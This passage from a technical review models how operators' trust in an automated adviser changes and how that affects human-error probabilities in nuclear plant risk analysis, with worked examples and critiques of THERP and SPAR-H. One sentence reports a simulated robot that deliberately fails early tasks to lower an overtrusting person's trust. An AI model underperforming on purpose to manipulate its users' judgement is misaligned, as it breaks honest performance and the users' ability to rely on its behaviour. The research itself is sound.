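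With long experience, trust settles at a fixed level. If the adviser is right a fraction r of the time, that level is

r × w_s / [r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f].

With the weights above, trust in an adviser that is right 95 per cent of the time is 0.86. If trust and reliability are on the same scale, the operator will always trust the adviser a little less than its reliability warrants.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. The participants steered the drones while an automated detector, which was 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable, searched the drones' pictures for threats. For each participant, Guo and Yang estimated typical parameters from the other 38, then adjusted them using that participant's trust ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial afterwards.

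The Beta model's typical prediction error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a model of Lee and Moray's type and 0.139 for Optimo, which normally also infers trust from the user's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the Beta model, because Guo and Yang adapted the other two to use only the automation's performance as input.

More frequent trust ratings reduced the error from 0.085, with a rating every 25 trials, to 0.059, with one every second trial. Operators will not be rating their trust during a tube rupture, so an analyst should expect larger errors than these.

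The model also fitted some people much better than others. Guo and Yang called the people whose trust followed the model Bayesian decision makers. A second group, the oscillators, reported trust that swung up and down, and a third, the disbelievers, reported low trust throughout. Four participants almost always gave very low ratings. An analyst who simulated only an average operator would miss these differences and the link they create between recommendations 4 and 5.

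Two of the model's assumptions fit the tube rupture poorly. Guo and Yang assume that the automation's reliability is constant and that people learn immediately whether it succeeded. In the tube rupture, the adviser is reliably right through recommendation 3 and reliably wrong after it, and an operator who follows recommendation 4 may at first count it as a success.

### Updates that slow down and updates that do not

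In the Beta model, each new experience matters less as the record grows. Error-correction models work differently. The simplest, often called the delta rule, moves trust a fixed fraction η of the way towards the latest result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

new trust = old trust + η × (result − old trust).

Recent experience then always counts for more than old experience. The table compares the Beta model with a delta rule with η = 0.23, which gives almost the same drop after an early failure.

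| | Beta model | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trust at the start | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After an immediate failure | 0.615 | 0.616 |
| Successes needed to recover | 12 | 3 |
| Trust after 100 successes from the start | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| After a failure at that point | 0.96 | 0.77 |

An experiment with one early failure could not easily distinguish the two models, but their predictions would differ greatly in a plant whose adviser had worked well for years. If the crew discovers that recommendation 4 was wrong, their trust when recommendation 5 arrives is almost unchanged under the Beta model but nearly a quarter lower under the delta rule.

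Researchers compared rules of both kinds using judgements from 240 students in three experiments. The students classified ships with advice from an automated aid. After each ship, they learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the probability that it would be right next time. In seven of the eight conditions, the aid's reliability changed without warning. In one of these, it fell from 90 to 30 per cent for 40 ships and then recovered.

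The most successful of the seven learning rules was a two-speed delta rule, which keeps a slow estimate and a fast one. The person normally uses the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, since a gap that large suggests that the aid's reliability has changed. After adjusting for the number of parameters, this rule ranked first in seven of the eight conditions and second in the other.

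In an invented example, both estimates start at 0.9, with a slow rate of 0.05, a fast rate of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.3. One failure lowers the slow estimate to 0.855 and the fast one to 0.54. The difference exceeds 0.3, so the person's judgement drops to the fast estimate, 0.54. If a success follows, the estimates rise to 0.86 and 0.72, and the judgement returns to the slow estimate, 0.86. Someone following this rule is therefore very sceptical just after an error but soon recovers. If a second failure follows instead, the judgement falls to 0.32.

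In every condition, a Beta model best described at most 9 per cent of the students with clear results. Unlike Guo and Yang's model, it gave successes and failures equal weight, but both models assume that an old experience counts as much as a new one.

The drones' reliability was constant for each participant, while the ship aid's usually changed. People might therefore update less and less when a system seems stable and pay more attention when it seems to have changed. That explanation is incomplete, because the two-speed rule also ranked first in the one condition where the ship aid's reliability stayed at 75 per cent. The measures also differed, since Guo and Yang used ratings of trust, while the students estimated reliability, which is only one part of trust.

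No single rule described every student. Depending on the condition, either the one-speed or the two-speed delta rule best described 26 to 61 per cent of the students with clear results, and a rule with no learning best described 7 to 47 per cent, possibly because some students made little effort to track the aid. An analyst could reasonably simulate a mixture of operators, some who react strongly to the latest error and others who hardly react.

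Trust models from 2025 and 2026 take different forms. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes a set of linear equations and a rule for switching between them, so that trust can respond differently to good and bad performance while each equation stays easy to interpret. *Iterative Recommendations based on Monte Carlo Sampling and Trust Estimation* (2025) models drivers' trust in route advice with a recency-weighted average, because people are known to depart from Bayesian updating. Its learning rate depends on how much the driver regrets a choice. *CRiDiT* (2026) returns to the Beta distribution but counts accepted and rejected advice instead of the adviser's successes and failures, which brings it closer to models that infer trust from behaviour.

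### The same mistake can cost more or less trust

The Beta model and the delta rule update trust using only whether the adviser was right. Yang and colleagues found that trust also depends on other things. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and then gave them 40 memory tests. In each test, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time.

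| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Bad advice lowered trust roughly three times as much as good advice raised it. Trust fell most when bad advice led people to abandon a correct answer. It fell less when they ignored the advice and got the answer right, although the aid had made the same mistake. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, a tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out.

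Trust rose more after good advice when the participant's own first answer had been wrong. Trust may also have fallen more after bad advice when the first answer had been right, but the evidence was too uncertain to establish this.

Recommendations 1 to 3, which the procedure also calls for, most closely match the top row of the table, where three pieces of good advice would add less than 4 points out of 100. A simulation that gave full credit for each could exaggerate the operator's trust at recommendation 4.

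Because of outcome bias, an operator who follows recommendation 4 and later sees the damage should lose more trust than one who rejects it and keeps the plant on course. Trust at recommendation 5 then depends on what the operator did at recommendation 4 as well as on the quality of the advice. Lee and Moray's equation can represent some of this effect, because it includes plant performance separately from faults. An analyst using the Beta model could give more weight to failures that caused harm, but would have to estimate that weight.

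The sizes of these changes do not transfer easily between settings. The largest fault in the pasteurisation plant lowered trust by about 3 points on a ten-point scale, while the worst case in the memory test lowered it by 5 points out of 100, possibly because faults were rare in the plant, whereas some participants in the memory test received bad advice on 12 of 40 trials. The ratio between losses and gains is probably a safer guide for a control room than either absolute figure, but it comes from young adults looking at photographs with little at stake.

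Yang and colleagues also question whether trust and self-confidence are independent. Gao and Lee's model gives them separate inputs and separate noise, and the operator compares them only at the end. But an operator who correctly overrules the adviser learns something about both the adviser and their own ability. If trust falls and self-confidence rises after the same event, preference changes faster than it would if only trust had changed.

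### When there is no new evidence

An emergency adviser might go unused for months. Most of these equations update trust only when an event occurs, so a modeller has to decide separately what happens to trust between events.

In both the Beta model and the delta rule, trust does not change with the passage of time alone. A crew that saw the adviser fail in a training session would return six months later with exactly the same distrust.

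Gao and Lee have belief drift back to where it started. When the operator has no information about the automation,

B(n) = B(n−1) + [initial belief − B(n−1)] / b₀.

The operator in the earlier example started with a belief of 1 and switched to manual when it had fallen to 0.344. If the operator can then no longer see how the automation is doing, belief moves back towards 1. With b₀ at 50, it recovers 2 per cent of the remaining gap at each step and takes 35 steps to recover half of the original gap. With b₀ at 1, it recovers fully in a single step, and the bad experience has no further effect on it.

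Gao and Lee tried b₀ values of 1, 50 and 10 billion, the last of which amounts to no drift. A value of 50 improved the fit by 5 per cent in one condition and made no difference in the other three. That improvement has no bearing on fading distrust of automation, because Gao and Lee assumed that participants could always observe the automation and so applied the drift only to beliefs about manual control.

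Gao and Lee's simulations suggest that being able to see the automation working matters more than drift. After a fault ended, simulated operators who could watch the automation returned to it sooner than those who could judge it only by using it. Gao and Lee think this could explain why trust recovered quickly in some earlier experiments and slowly in others. Trust in an automated control-room adviser should therefore recover fairly quickly once its advice is right again, if operators still read its recommendations. They may well read them, because Lee found that people monitored automation more often when they did not trust it.

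Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a model by Akash and colleagues in which trust moves partway towards each of three values at every step: the latest experience, a weighted average of past trust (the memory), and the person's general expectation (the fixed bias). If an analyst leaves out the experience term to represent a period without advice, trust eventually returns to the general expectation, though the average of past trust slows the change.

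If trust drifts back to a starting level, the analyst has to measure that level well. *CRiDiT* sets initial trust by rescaling questionnaire answers to a 0–1 scale and averaging them. The items include privacy concern and risk aversion, and the scoring does not reverse them, so a more worried person starts with a higher trust score. An analyst who copied this method could start the simulation with the most cautious operators scored among the most trusting.

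Nuclear crews already train in simulators, so a plant could measure the drift directly. It could ask crews to rate the adviser at the end of one training session and again at the start of the next, before they see any new advice.

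## Trust as a hidden state inferred from behaviour

Crews can't rate their trust in an adviser every minute during an accident, because the questions would interrupt their work. Sensors are one alternative, though Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava note in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) that equipment such as an electrode cap has limited use outside experiments. An analyst can also observe behaviour continuously, including whether operators accept advice, when they take over and how long they take to respond.

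Some modellers treat trust as a hidden state that nobody observes directly. Direct update rules calculate trust from the adviser's record, while a hidden-state model also uses the operator's behaviour and infers the level of trust that would best explain it.

### One update, step by step

The simplest hidden-state model has two trust levels, high and low, and three sets of probabilities. These give the chance that trust starts high, that it changes after good or bad advice, and that the operator relies on the adviser at each trust level.

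As a hypothetical example, suppose an operator has a 0.6 probability of high trust when recommendation 3 arrives. The operator accepts advice without checking it with probability 0.9 at high trust and 0.4 at low trust. Good advice raises low trust to high with probability 0.2 and does not change high trust.

This operator checks the gauges before accepting recommendation 3. High-trust operators check 10 per cent of the time and low-trust operators 60 per cent, so by Bayes' rule

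P(high, given a check) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.20.

Recommendation 3 then turns out to be right, which raises the probability of high trust to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.2, or 0.36. The chance that the operator accepts recommendation 4 unchecked is 0.36 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.4, or 0.58. If the operator had accepted recommendation 3 unchecked, this chance would be 0.81. The advice was equally good in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the operator's observed behaviour.

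An analyst preparing a PRA cannot observe the operator, because the accident has not happened. The backward step still helps to estimate the probabilities from experiments. A simulation could then draw a random trust level for each simulated operator and change it after each recommendation.

### A robot that asks for help

Mangalindan and colleagues estimated such a model from the behaviour of students supervising a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. In each of 71 trials, the robot either tried to collect an object or asked the student to do it by remote control. Students who expected a failure could interrupt and take over. The robot's attempts succeeded 97 per cent of the time in easy trials and 75 per cent in hard ones, where an obstacle blocked the direct path. The researchers recruited 39 students, dropped six for problems such as inattention, and fitted one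 two-level model to the combined data from the other 33.

The fitting method alternates between estimating the hidden trust levels from the current probabilities and adjusting the probabilities to fit those levels. The table shows the resulting probabilities that trust changed after each event, with the reported uncertainties. An interruption counts as a failure in the model.

| Event | Low trust becomes high | High trust becomes low |
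|---|---|---|
| Success, easy trial | 0 ± 0.09 | 0 ± 0.04 |
| Failure, easy trial | 0 ± 0.56 | 0.71 ± 0.19 |
| Request for help, easy trial | 0 ± 0.34 | 0 ± 0.11 |
| Success, hard trial | 0.64 ± 0.27 | 0 ± 0.04 |
| Failure, hard trial | 0.12 ± 0.30 | 0.33 ± 0.07 |
| Request for help, hard trial | 0.13 ± 0.17 | 0 ± 0.06 |

Success in easy trials did nothing to restore trust, though success in hard trials often did, so routine advice such as recommendations 1 to 3 might not restore a distrustful crew's trust. Mangalindan and colleagues also suggest that asking for help in hard trials can build trust, but the uncertainty is larger than the estimated effect.

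Trust made almost no difference to reliance in easy trials, where students let the robot try with probability 1 at high trust and 0.97 at low trust. In hard trials, these probabilities were 0.94 and 0.43.

Mangalindan and colleagues do not report how accurately the model predicted individual choices, but they checked it in two other ways. One was to compare its estimates with students' own trust ratings, which the model had not used. Students gave these ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 after each shelf, and nobody gave a rating below 3. The estimated probability of high trust rose with the ratings, following a curve that gives 0.46 at 3, 0.81 at 5 and 0.88 at 10. The hidden state therefore distinguishes low trust from moderate trust but hardly separates moderate from complete trust.

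For the other check, they put the model into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. The robot tracked the probability that trust was high and chose the action with the best expected long-run score. A success earned 3 points, a failure lost 4, a request for help earned 1 and an interruption earned nothing. If the student did not interrupt, an attempt in a hard trial earned an average of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points. Allowing for interruptions, the average was 1.18 points at high trust and 0.54 at low trust. The robot should therefore ask for help in a hard trial unless the probability of high trust is above about 0.73, the same threshold that the POMDP produced.

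With 18 new students, this robot had a median score of 84, compared with 69 for one that ignored trust and never asked for help. The fitted model's probabilities imply an average advantage of at most about 4 points over the 40 trials, so the rest of the difference may come from chance or from an effect of asking for help that the model leaves out.

### OPTIMo and other decision models

Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek had introduced a more detailed model in 2015, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo). Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, describes how it estimates trust on a continuous scale from 0 to 1 every few seconds. The model first predicts trust from the robot's performance:

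new trust = old trust + bias + a × performance + b × change in performance + noise.

The model then checks which trust levels are consistent with what the supervisor did. Interventions are more likely when trust is low, when trust has just fallen, or when the supervisor has a reason unrelated to trust, such as steering the robot to a new target. Occasional ratings and button presses for "trust gained" or "trust lost" narrow the estimate further.

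Xu tested OPTIMo on 21 robotics researchers supervising a simulated drone that followed roads, coastlines and other boundaries. Each person had a separate model, which learned from five one-minute sessions and made predictions for the next five. For one participant whose results Xu presents in detail, the typical error in predicted trust ratings was 0.09, though the test included only five ratings. In 72 per cent of three-second windows, the model correctly predicted whether this person would intervene. That figure is hard to judge on its own, because always predicting "no intervention" would do equally well for someone who intervened in 28 per cent of windows.

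Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, used a POMDP to choose the order in which a robot cleared objects from a table. For each object, a person could intervene or let the robot take it. The trust-aware robot began with plastic bottles and left the wine glass until last, while a short-sighted robot began with the glass. In an online test with 201 people, the trust-aware order reduced interventions by 54 per cent for a can of fish and 31 per cent for the glass.

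Average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the benefit came largely from attempting the risky object after trust had risen. A similar order is dangerous in the tube rupture, where the wrong recommendations follow three correct ones. Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that was likely to drop the glass. When the person seemed too trusting, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles first, so that the person would step in before it reached the glass.

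Later models change the hidden states or the evidence used to infer them. Mangalindan and colleagues describe a model by Akash and colleagues that adds workload as a second hidden state and uses both trust and workload to decide how much explanation a system should give. Including workload is useful for a control room, where an overloaded operator might accept advice unchecked without trusting it. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes a model by Li, Lu and Yin that is even closer to the setting of automated advice, because it uses hidden trust levels to predict whether people rely on an AI's recommendations.

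*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) keeps two trust levels but includes messages that the robot can send to repair trust after a failure. If the person makes the delivery by hand, the model records no outcome for the robot. A control-room version would need to record an outcome even when the operator rejects advice, because the operator may still find out whether the advice was right. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025) combines continuous mental states with a yes-or-no choice to rely on an automated car, and fits a separate model to each of 16 participants.

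### Confident and skeptical drivers

Separate models are worthwhile if people's trust changes in different ways. Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, using an online driving simulation. Participants watched an automated car pass through ten junctions, pressed a key if they wanted to take over, and rated their trust after each junction. At some junctions the car braked late and hard.

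Among the 138 people in the main analysis, trust had three phases. It grew while the car drove well, fell sharply when the car braked late, and then recovered more slowly than it had first grown. People differed widely within each phase. A clustering method divided them into 102 "confident" and 36 "skeptical" participants. The skeptical group started with less trust, lost it faster and trusted the car less during recovery, even at junctions where they did not take over.

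Liu and colleagues then fitted a hidden-state model to estimate trust from takeovers and driving conditions without new ratings. They scored its takeover predictions with F1, which falls with missed takeovers and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect prediction. One model for everyone scored 0.42, while separate models scored 0.47 for the confident group and 0.65 for the skeptical group. The separate models also reduced the squared error in predicted trust by 31 per cent overall. Grouping people by age, gender or driving style helped much less.

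These gains are probably overstated, because Liu and colleagues sorted participants using trust ratings from the whole drive. For a new driver, a system would have to choose the group from the first few junctions. Two groups may also be too few, since *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* uses the same three groups as Guo and Yang.

A model of the average operator can obscure the operators an analyst most needs to identify, those who keep accepting advice after noticing a failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three-quarters of operators accept advice with probability 0.9 before they notice a failure and 0.8 afterwards, while the rest go from 0.5 to 0.1. Most operators have hardly changed and would probably accept the next wrong recommendation, but the average falls from 0.80 to 0.63, which looks like a moderate increase in caution by everyone.

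Fitting one model to everyone's data can also make differences between people look like changes within them. Mangalindan and colleagues' model would tend to assign the low-trust state to a student who regularly interrupted the robot, even if that student's attitude never changed. If trust varies mostly between operators rather than over time, a calculation with two fixed types of operator, like the earlier one for dependence, would be enough.

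### Does the hidden state have to be trust?

The hidden state in these models is whatever makes reliance more or less likely after certain events. It could be trust, but it could also be fatigue, workload or a belief that the task has become harder. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* notes that researchers often treat reliance on AI recommendations as trust behaviour. An analyst who infers trust from reliance and then uses it to explain the same reliance is using circular reasoning.

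For the participant described above, OPTIMo predicts a near-certain intervention at any level of trust if the robot fails throughout a three-second window. If the robot is working well, intervention becomes likely only when trust is below about 0.43. The prediction therefore depends mostly on recent performance. When Xu's participants repeated the same scenarios, their trust ratings changed but their rate of intervention did not change detectably.

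Chen and colleagues' model with trust fitted people's choices slightly better than their model without it (log-likelihood −153.4 against −156.4), but it had at least three more parameters. The Akaike information criterion, a common way to penalise complexity, subtracts one unit of log-likelihood per parameter, which would cancel nearly all of the gain. The model without trust also assumed that people's expectations of the robot never changed, so adding any memory of the robot's performance might have improved the fit, whether or not that memory represented trust.

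Chen and colleagues reply that trust is "a compact approximation of the interaction history". On this view, the hidden state is a useful summary of the past and its name matters little. Mangalindan and colleagues defend the name, citing the match with students' ratings. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, report that critics have dismissed trust and mental workload as "folk" models with little scientific basis, while defenders point to a large body of experiments. Wang and Pinto consider such states hard to define and measure but useful in engineering.

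The first reply is good enough for an analyst who predicts behaviour under the conditions of the original experiment, but it is weaker when those conditions change. Suppose a plant installs a clearer pressure gauge. If the hidden state is trust in the adviser, the analyst can keep its estimated values and change only the effort of checking. If the state is really reluctance to spend time checking, the gauge changes the state itself and the old estimates no longer apply.

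Trust ratings and the hidden state both fall after failures, so the match between them does not establish that the hidden state represents trust. A simple count of recent failures might match the ratings just as well. Researchers could test this by fitting the hidden-state model and the failure count to one group, then comparing how well each predicts ratings and reliance in another.

An experiment could separate trust from other causes of accepting advice. Researchers could tell half the crews that the adviser has a poor record, then give every crew the same advice, gauges and time. If the hidden state is trust, its estimated level should fall in the warned crews, along with their trust ratings. In another condition, researchers could say nothing about the adviser's record and shorten the time available for checking. If the model's trust estimate then rises while the ratings stay the same,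 the estimate is responding to time pressure rather than trust. Eye tracking and response times would provide a further test, since a trust level inferred only from accepted advice should also predict how often operators look at the gauges and how long they hesitate.

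## When changing trust alters the calculated error probability

A calculation for recommendations 4 and 5, using only illustrative inputs, shows when a model of changing trust would give a different result from a worksheet. Suppose half of all operators are trusting and accept any wrong recommendation with probability 0.40, while the other half are sceptical and accept it with probability 0.05. The average, 0.225, is the best estimate a worksheet user could make with a single score.

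### Trust that differs between operators but never changes

An analyst who treats the two decisions as independent multiplies 0.225 by itself and gets 0.051. This is too low, because the same operator makes both decisions. The analyst has to square each operator's probability first and take the average afterwards:

P(both) = ½ × 0.40² + ½ × 0.05² = 0.081.

The gap between the two answers is the variance. If p is an operator's acceptance probability and E stands for the average over operators,

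E[p²] = E[p]² + Var(p).

Here that is 0.0506 + 0.0306 = 0.0813. The variance is zero only if all operators are alike, so the independent calculation is always too low when trust stays fixed and operators differ.

R. G. Easterling of Sandia National Laboratories made this argument in an appendix to the 1980 draft of the NRC's THERP handbook, so it is about as old as HRA's dependence rules. Easterling averages the probability of two failures over operators of different skill, warns that ignoring this variation can lead to underestimates, and suggests that an analyst without data could sort conditions into good, fair and poor. The final handbook kept this treatment, according to *A Dynamic Approach to Modeling Dependence Between Human Failure Events*, but most methods adopted the five dependence levels instead.

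The size of the error depends on how much operators differ relative to their average.

| Operators | Average | Both, if independent | Both, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accept with probability 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Half 0.40, half 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.051 | 0.081 |
| Half 0.45, half never | 0.225 | 0.051 | 0.101 |
| One in twenty 0.40, the rest 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.0006 | 0.0080 |

The last row is worrying because the average looks low, but a few very trusting operators account for nearly all the double acceptances. The independent calculation for that row is too low by a factor of 13.

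To estimate the variance, researchers need several decisions from each person. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) comes close by fitting the Beta model to each participant separately and finding three types of trust dynamics. But these types describe how trust changes, and an analyst would still need to know how often people of each type accept wrong advice.

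### Which level of dependence fits

With fixed trust, an operator who has followed recommendation 4 follows recommendation 5 with probability 0.081/0.225, or 0.361. The table compares this with THERP's five levels.

| Level | Follows 5, given 4 | Follows both |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.225 | 0.051 |
| Low | 0.264 | 0.059 |
| Moderate | 0.336 | 0.076 |
| *Exact, with fixed trust* | *0.361* | *0.081* |
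| High | 0.613 | 0.138 |
| Complete | 1 | 0.225 |

As in the earlier example with two kinds of operator, moderate dependence comes close, giving an answer 7 per cent too low. High dependence gives an answer 70 per cent too high. But the worksheet does not connect the level of dependence to trust, and the level in SPAR-H's table for these two decisions, complete dependence, gives nearly three times the exact answer.

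Data could replace the analyst's choice. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, estimate the fraction a by which dependence moves an error probability towards 1. If c is the observed probability of a second failure after a first, and p the probability of the second failure on its own, then

a = (c − p) / (1 − p).

In the example, a is 17.6 per cent, slightly above THERP's 14.3 per cent for moderate dependence and far below its 50 per cent for high dependence. When trust is fixed, the formula simplifies to Var(p) / (E[p] × (1 − E[p])). An analyst who knew how widely operators differed could therefore calculate the level of dependence instead of judging it.

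Yang and Park applied their formula to students starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, a ranged from 20 to 100 per cent. These estimates are very rough, because both actions in each pair failed in only one or two of 12 to 16 trials. Yang and Park also set p to SPAR-H's nominal 0.001, although students failed some of the actions in a third of trials. For one pair, using the second action's observed failure rate of 0.33 would lower a from 53 to 30 per cent. Yang and Park avoided the observed rate because it may already include the influence of earlier errors, but 0.001 is almost certainly too low for these students.

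A third wrong recommendation would make the calculation that assumes independence less accurate. The exact probability of following all three is 0.032, against 0.011 for independent decisions. Assuming moderate dependence gives 0.025, partly because THERP makes each task depend only on the one immediately before it. But an operator who has followed two wrong recommendations is more likely to be a trusting one than an operator who has followed one, so the probability of following the next rises from 0.361 after one to 0.395 after two.

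### When the operator notices the first error

So far, following recommendation 4 has revealed something about the operator but has not changed them. Cheng and colleagues call this static causal dependence. In dynamic causal dependence, the first outcome changes the conditions for the second decision. This would happen if the operator saw the level in generator B rising and blamed the adviser.

Suppose every operator who follows recommendation 4 notices the error and is then half as likely to accept the next recommendation. The trusting operators' probability falls to 0.20 and the sceptical operators' to 0.025, so

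P(both) = ½ × 0.40 × 0.20 + ½ × 0.05 × 0.025 = 0.041.

This is lower than the 0.051 for independent decisions. The estimate that assumes independence was too low when nobody noticed the error and is now too high by a quarter. The estimate that assumes moderate dependence was almost right before and is now too high by 86 per cent. An analyst therefore can't tell whether a worksheet overestimates or underestimates the error probability without knowing what feedback the operator gets.

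Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, add that new information has no effect on dependence if the operator explains it away, and that a slip by someone who understands the situation does not make another error more likely. An analyst using their guidance would probably set dependence to zero after a noticed error. In the example, though, the operators still differ, and a noticed error has to reduce acceptance by at least 38 per cent to bring the joint probability down to 0.051 or below.

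The joint probability also depends on which operators notice the error, because the trusting half account for 98 per cent of the double acceptances. If only the sceptical operators noticed it, the joint probability would fall only from 0.0813 to 0.0806. Trusting operators probably check the gauges less, so an analyst who applied one average rate of noticing to everyone would overestimate the benefit of a better display.

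THERP has no dependence level for cases where a first error makes a second less likely. The draft handbook considers "only positive dependence", and Yang and Park's procedure would change this example's dependence of −5.7 per cent to zero. Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, argue that HRA also needs negative dependence. They describe an operator who fails to start one pump and is then more likely to start the next one correctly. They propose extra levels below independence. For a second task with an error probability of 0.225, low negative dependence gives 0.197 and intermediate gives 0.169. The example's error probability, 0.181, lies between them. Herberger and Boring's numerical criticism of THERP is less convincing, because they compare THERP's probability of both failures with the conditional probability of the second.

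An analyst can also work without the formulas, as the draft handbook does for a technician who has set up test equipment wrongly and then checks three instruments, all of which seem to need adjustment. If the mistake is small, the handbook assumes that the technician always adjusts the first instrument but becomes suspicious at the second 90 per cent of the time. Similar reasoning would work for recommendation 5. The NRC's newer dependency model, IDHEAS-DEP, encourages this reasoning by having the analyst work out how a first failure affects the context of later actions.

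A simulation can miss the effect of feedback too. Ahn, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Approach to Dependency Analysis in Human Reliability Analysis*, applied HUNTER's PSF equations to a steam generator tube rupture, using the timing of a 2002 event at the Hanul plant in South Korea. Only stress and fitness for duty changed over time, and neither would be affected if an adviser turned out to be wrong. Stress from the first four tasks had faded by the time the fifth and last began, about ten hours into the event, but a crew would probably still remember bad advice after that long.

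### The order of good and bad advice

In the tube rupture, the wrong recommendations come after three right ones. The Beta model can show how much this order matters. In this example, trust starts at 8/(8 + 2), a success has a weight of 1 and a failure has a weight of 3. The operator accepts a recommendation with a probability equal to half their trust, and every error is visible before the next recommendation.

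After three successes, trust is 11/13 and the operator accepts recommendation 4, which is wrong, with probability 0.423. The error lowers trust to 11/16, so the operator accepts recommendation 5, also wrong, with probability 0.344. The probability of accepting both is 0.145. If the two wrong recommendations came first, the operator would accept them with probabilities 0.400 and 0.308, and the joint probability would be 0.123. The joint probability is therefore 18 per cent higher when the errors come last, although the number of errors is the same.

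The next table adds the case in which the operator mistakes the first error for a success.

| Position of the wrong recommendations | First error noticed | First error taken for a success |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.123 | 0.164 |
| Fourth and fifth | 0.145 | 0.181 |

Feedback matters more than order in these cases. A worksheet user who scored both acceptances at 0.40 and treated them as independent would get 0.16, which is too high for both cases in the middle column and too low for both in the last.

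The size of the order effect depends on the weights. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) reports fitted weights of 3.79 for successes and 4.54 for failures. With these weights and the same starting trust, the joint probabilities are 0.169 and 0.110, the first 54 per cent higher than the second. This comparison only tests sensitivity to the weights, because the fitted model updates trust many times within one robot task, not once per recommendation.

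Past experience can reduce the effect of order. If trust starts at 80/(80 + 20), the same level but with ten times the experience, and the weights are again 1 and 3, the two orders differ by less than 2 per cent. Under the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.23, they differ by 29 per cent however long the operator has used the adviser. Whether an experienced crew's worksheet needs to account for order therefore depends on which of these two reasonable learning rules is used.

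Under moderate dependence, THERP would lower an error probability of 0.40 to 0.34 after a success on the previous task, whereas the Beta model raises it to 0.42 after three pieces of good advice.

In Cheng and colleagues' relief-valve example, the earlier success lowered the next HEP by only 2 per cent, and a calculation error makes even that reduction too large. When updating the probability of poor teamwork, they divided by 1 instead of by 0.987, the probability of the observed success. The result should have fallen from 0.438 to 0.436, not to 0.430.

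### When one score is enough

For a single decision, a worksheet score is sufficient if it is the correct average over operators, because the PRA then uses only E[p], which has no variance term. If the adviser gave just one wrong recommendation, an analyst who entered 0.225 would get the same answer as a perfect simulation of every operator's trust. Earlier changes in trust affect the result only through the acceptance probabilities at that moment.

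The model has to average operators' acceptance probabilities rather than their trust. Suppose operators accept wrong advice with probability 0.40 if their trust is at least 0.7, and with probability 0.05 otherwise. If everyone's trust is 0.72, the average acceptance probability is 0.40. If half have a trust of 0.94 and half 0.50, average trust is still 0.72, but the average acceptance probability is 0.225. Questionnaire results that give only the crews' mean trust would not show this difference.

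With repeated decisions, a threshold can turn a small change in trust into a large change in the calculated error probability. In the Beta model with a failure weight of 2 and this threshold, one visible error after three right recommendations lowers trust from 0.85 to 0.73. Trust is still above the threshold, so the probability of accepting both wrong recommendations is 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16. If the wrong recommendations come first, the first error lowers trust from 0.80 to 0.67, which is below the threshold, and the joint probability is 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02. The order of the recommendations therefore changes the probability eightfold, whereas it would change it by only 16 per cent if the probability of acceptance were half of trust.

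A worksheet is therefore most likely to miscalculate the error probability when an operator makes several decisions and can learn from the early ones, especially if the operator starts checking once trust falls below a threshold. If there is neither a threshold nor a small group of very trusting operators, the error may be tolerable. In the main example, the joint probability ranges from 0.041 to 0.081 depending on feedback, a factor of two, whereas the choice between "poor" and "missing/misleading" for SPAR-H's interface factor changes a single HEP by a factor of five. An analyst who does not know the average acceptance probability should measure that first.

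The corrections need little computing. A spreadsheet with two or three kinds of operator, a rule for noticing errors and a rule for updating trust would reproduce every figure in the example. The analyst could then vary the rules and check whether the joint probability changes enough to justify a full simulation.

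## Does trust predict reliance?

The argument for simulating trust assumes that experience with an adviser changes an operator's trust, that trust changes how often the operator relies on the adviser, and that reliance changes the error probability. The pasteurisation, drone and memory experiments support the first assumption. The third is true almost by definition, because an operator who accepts recommendation 4 has made the error. The second is doubtful, and if it is false, a simulation could track trust accurately without improving the estimate of the error probability.

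### Seventeen Army aviators

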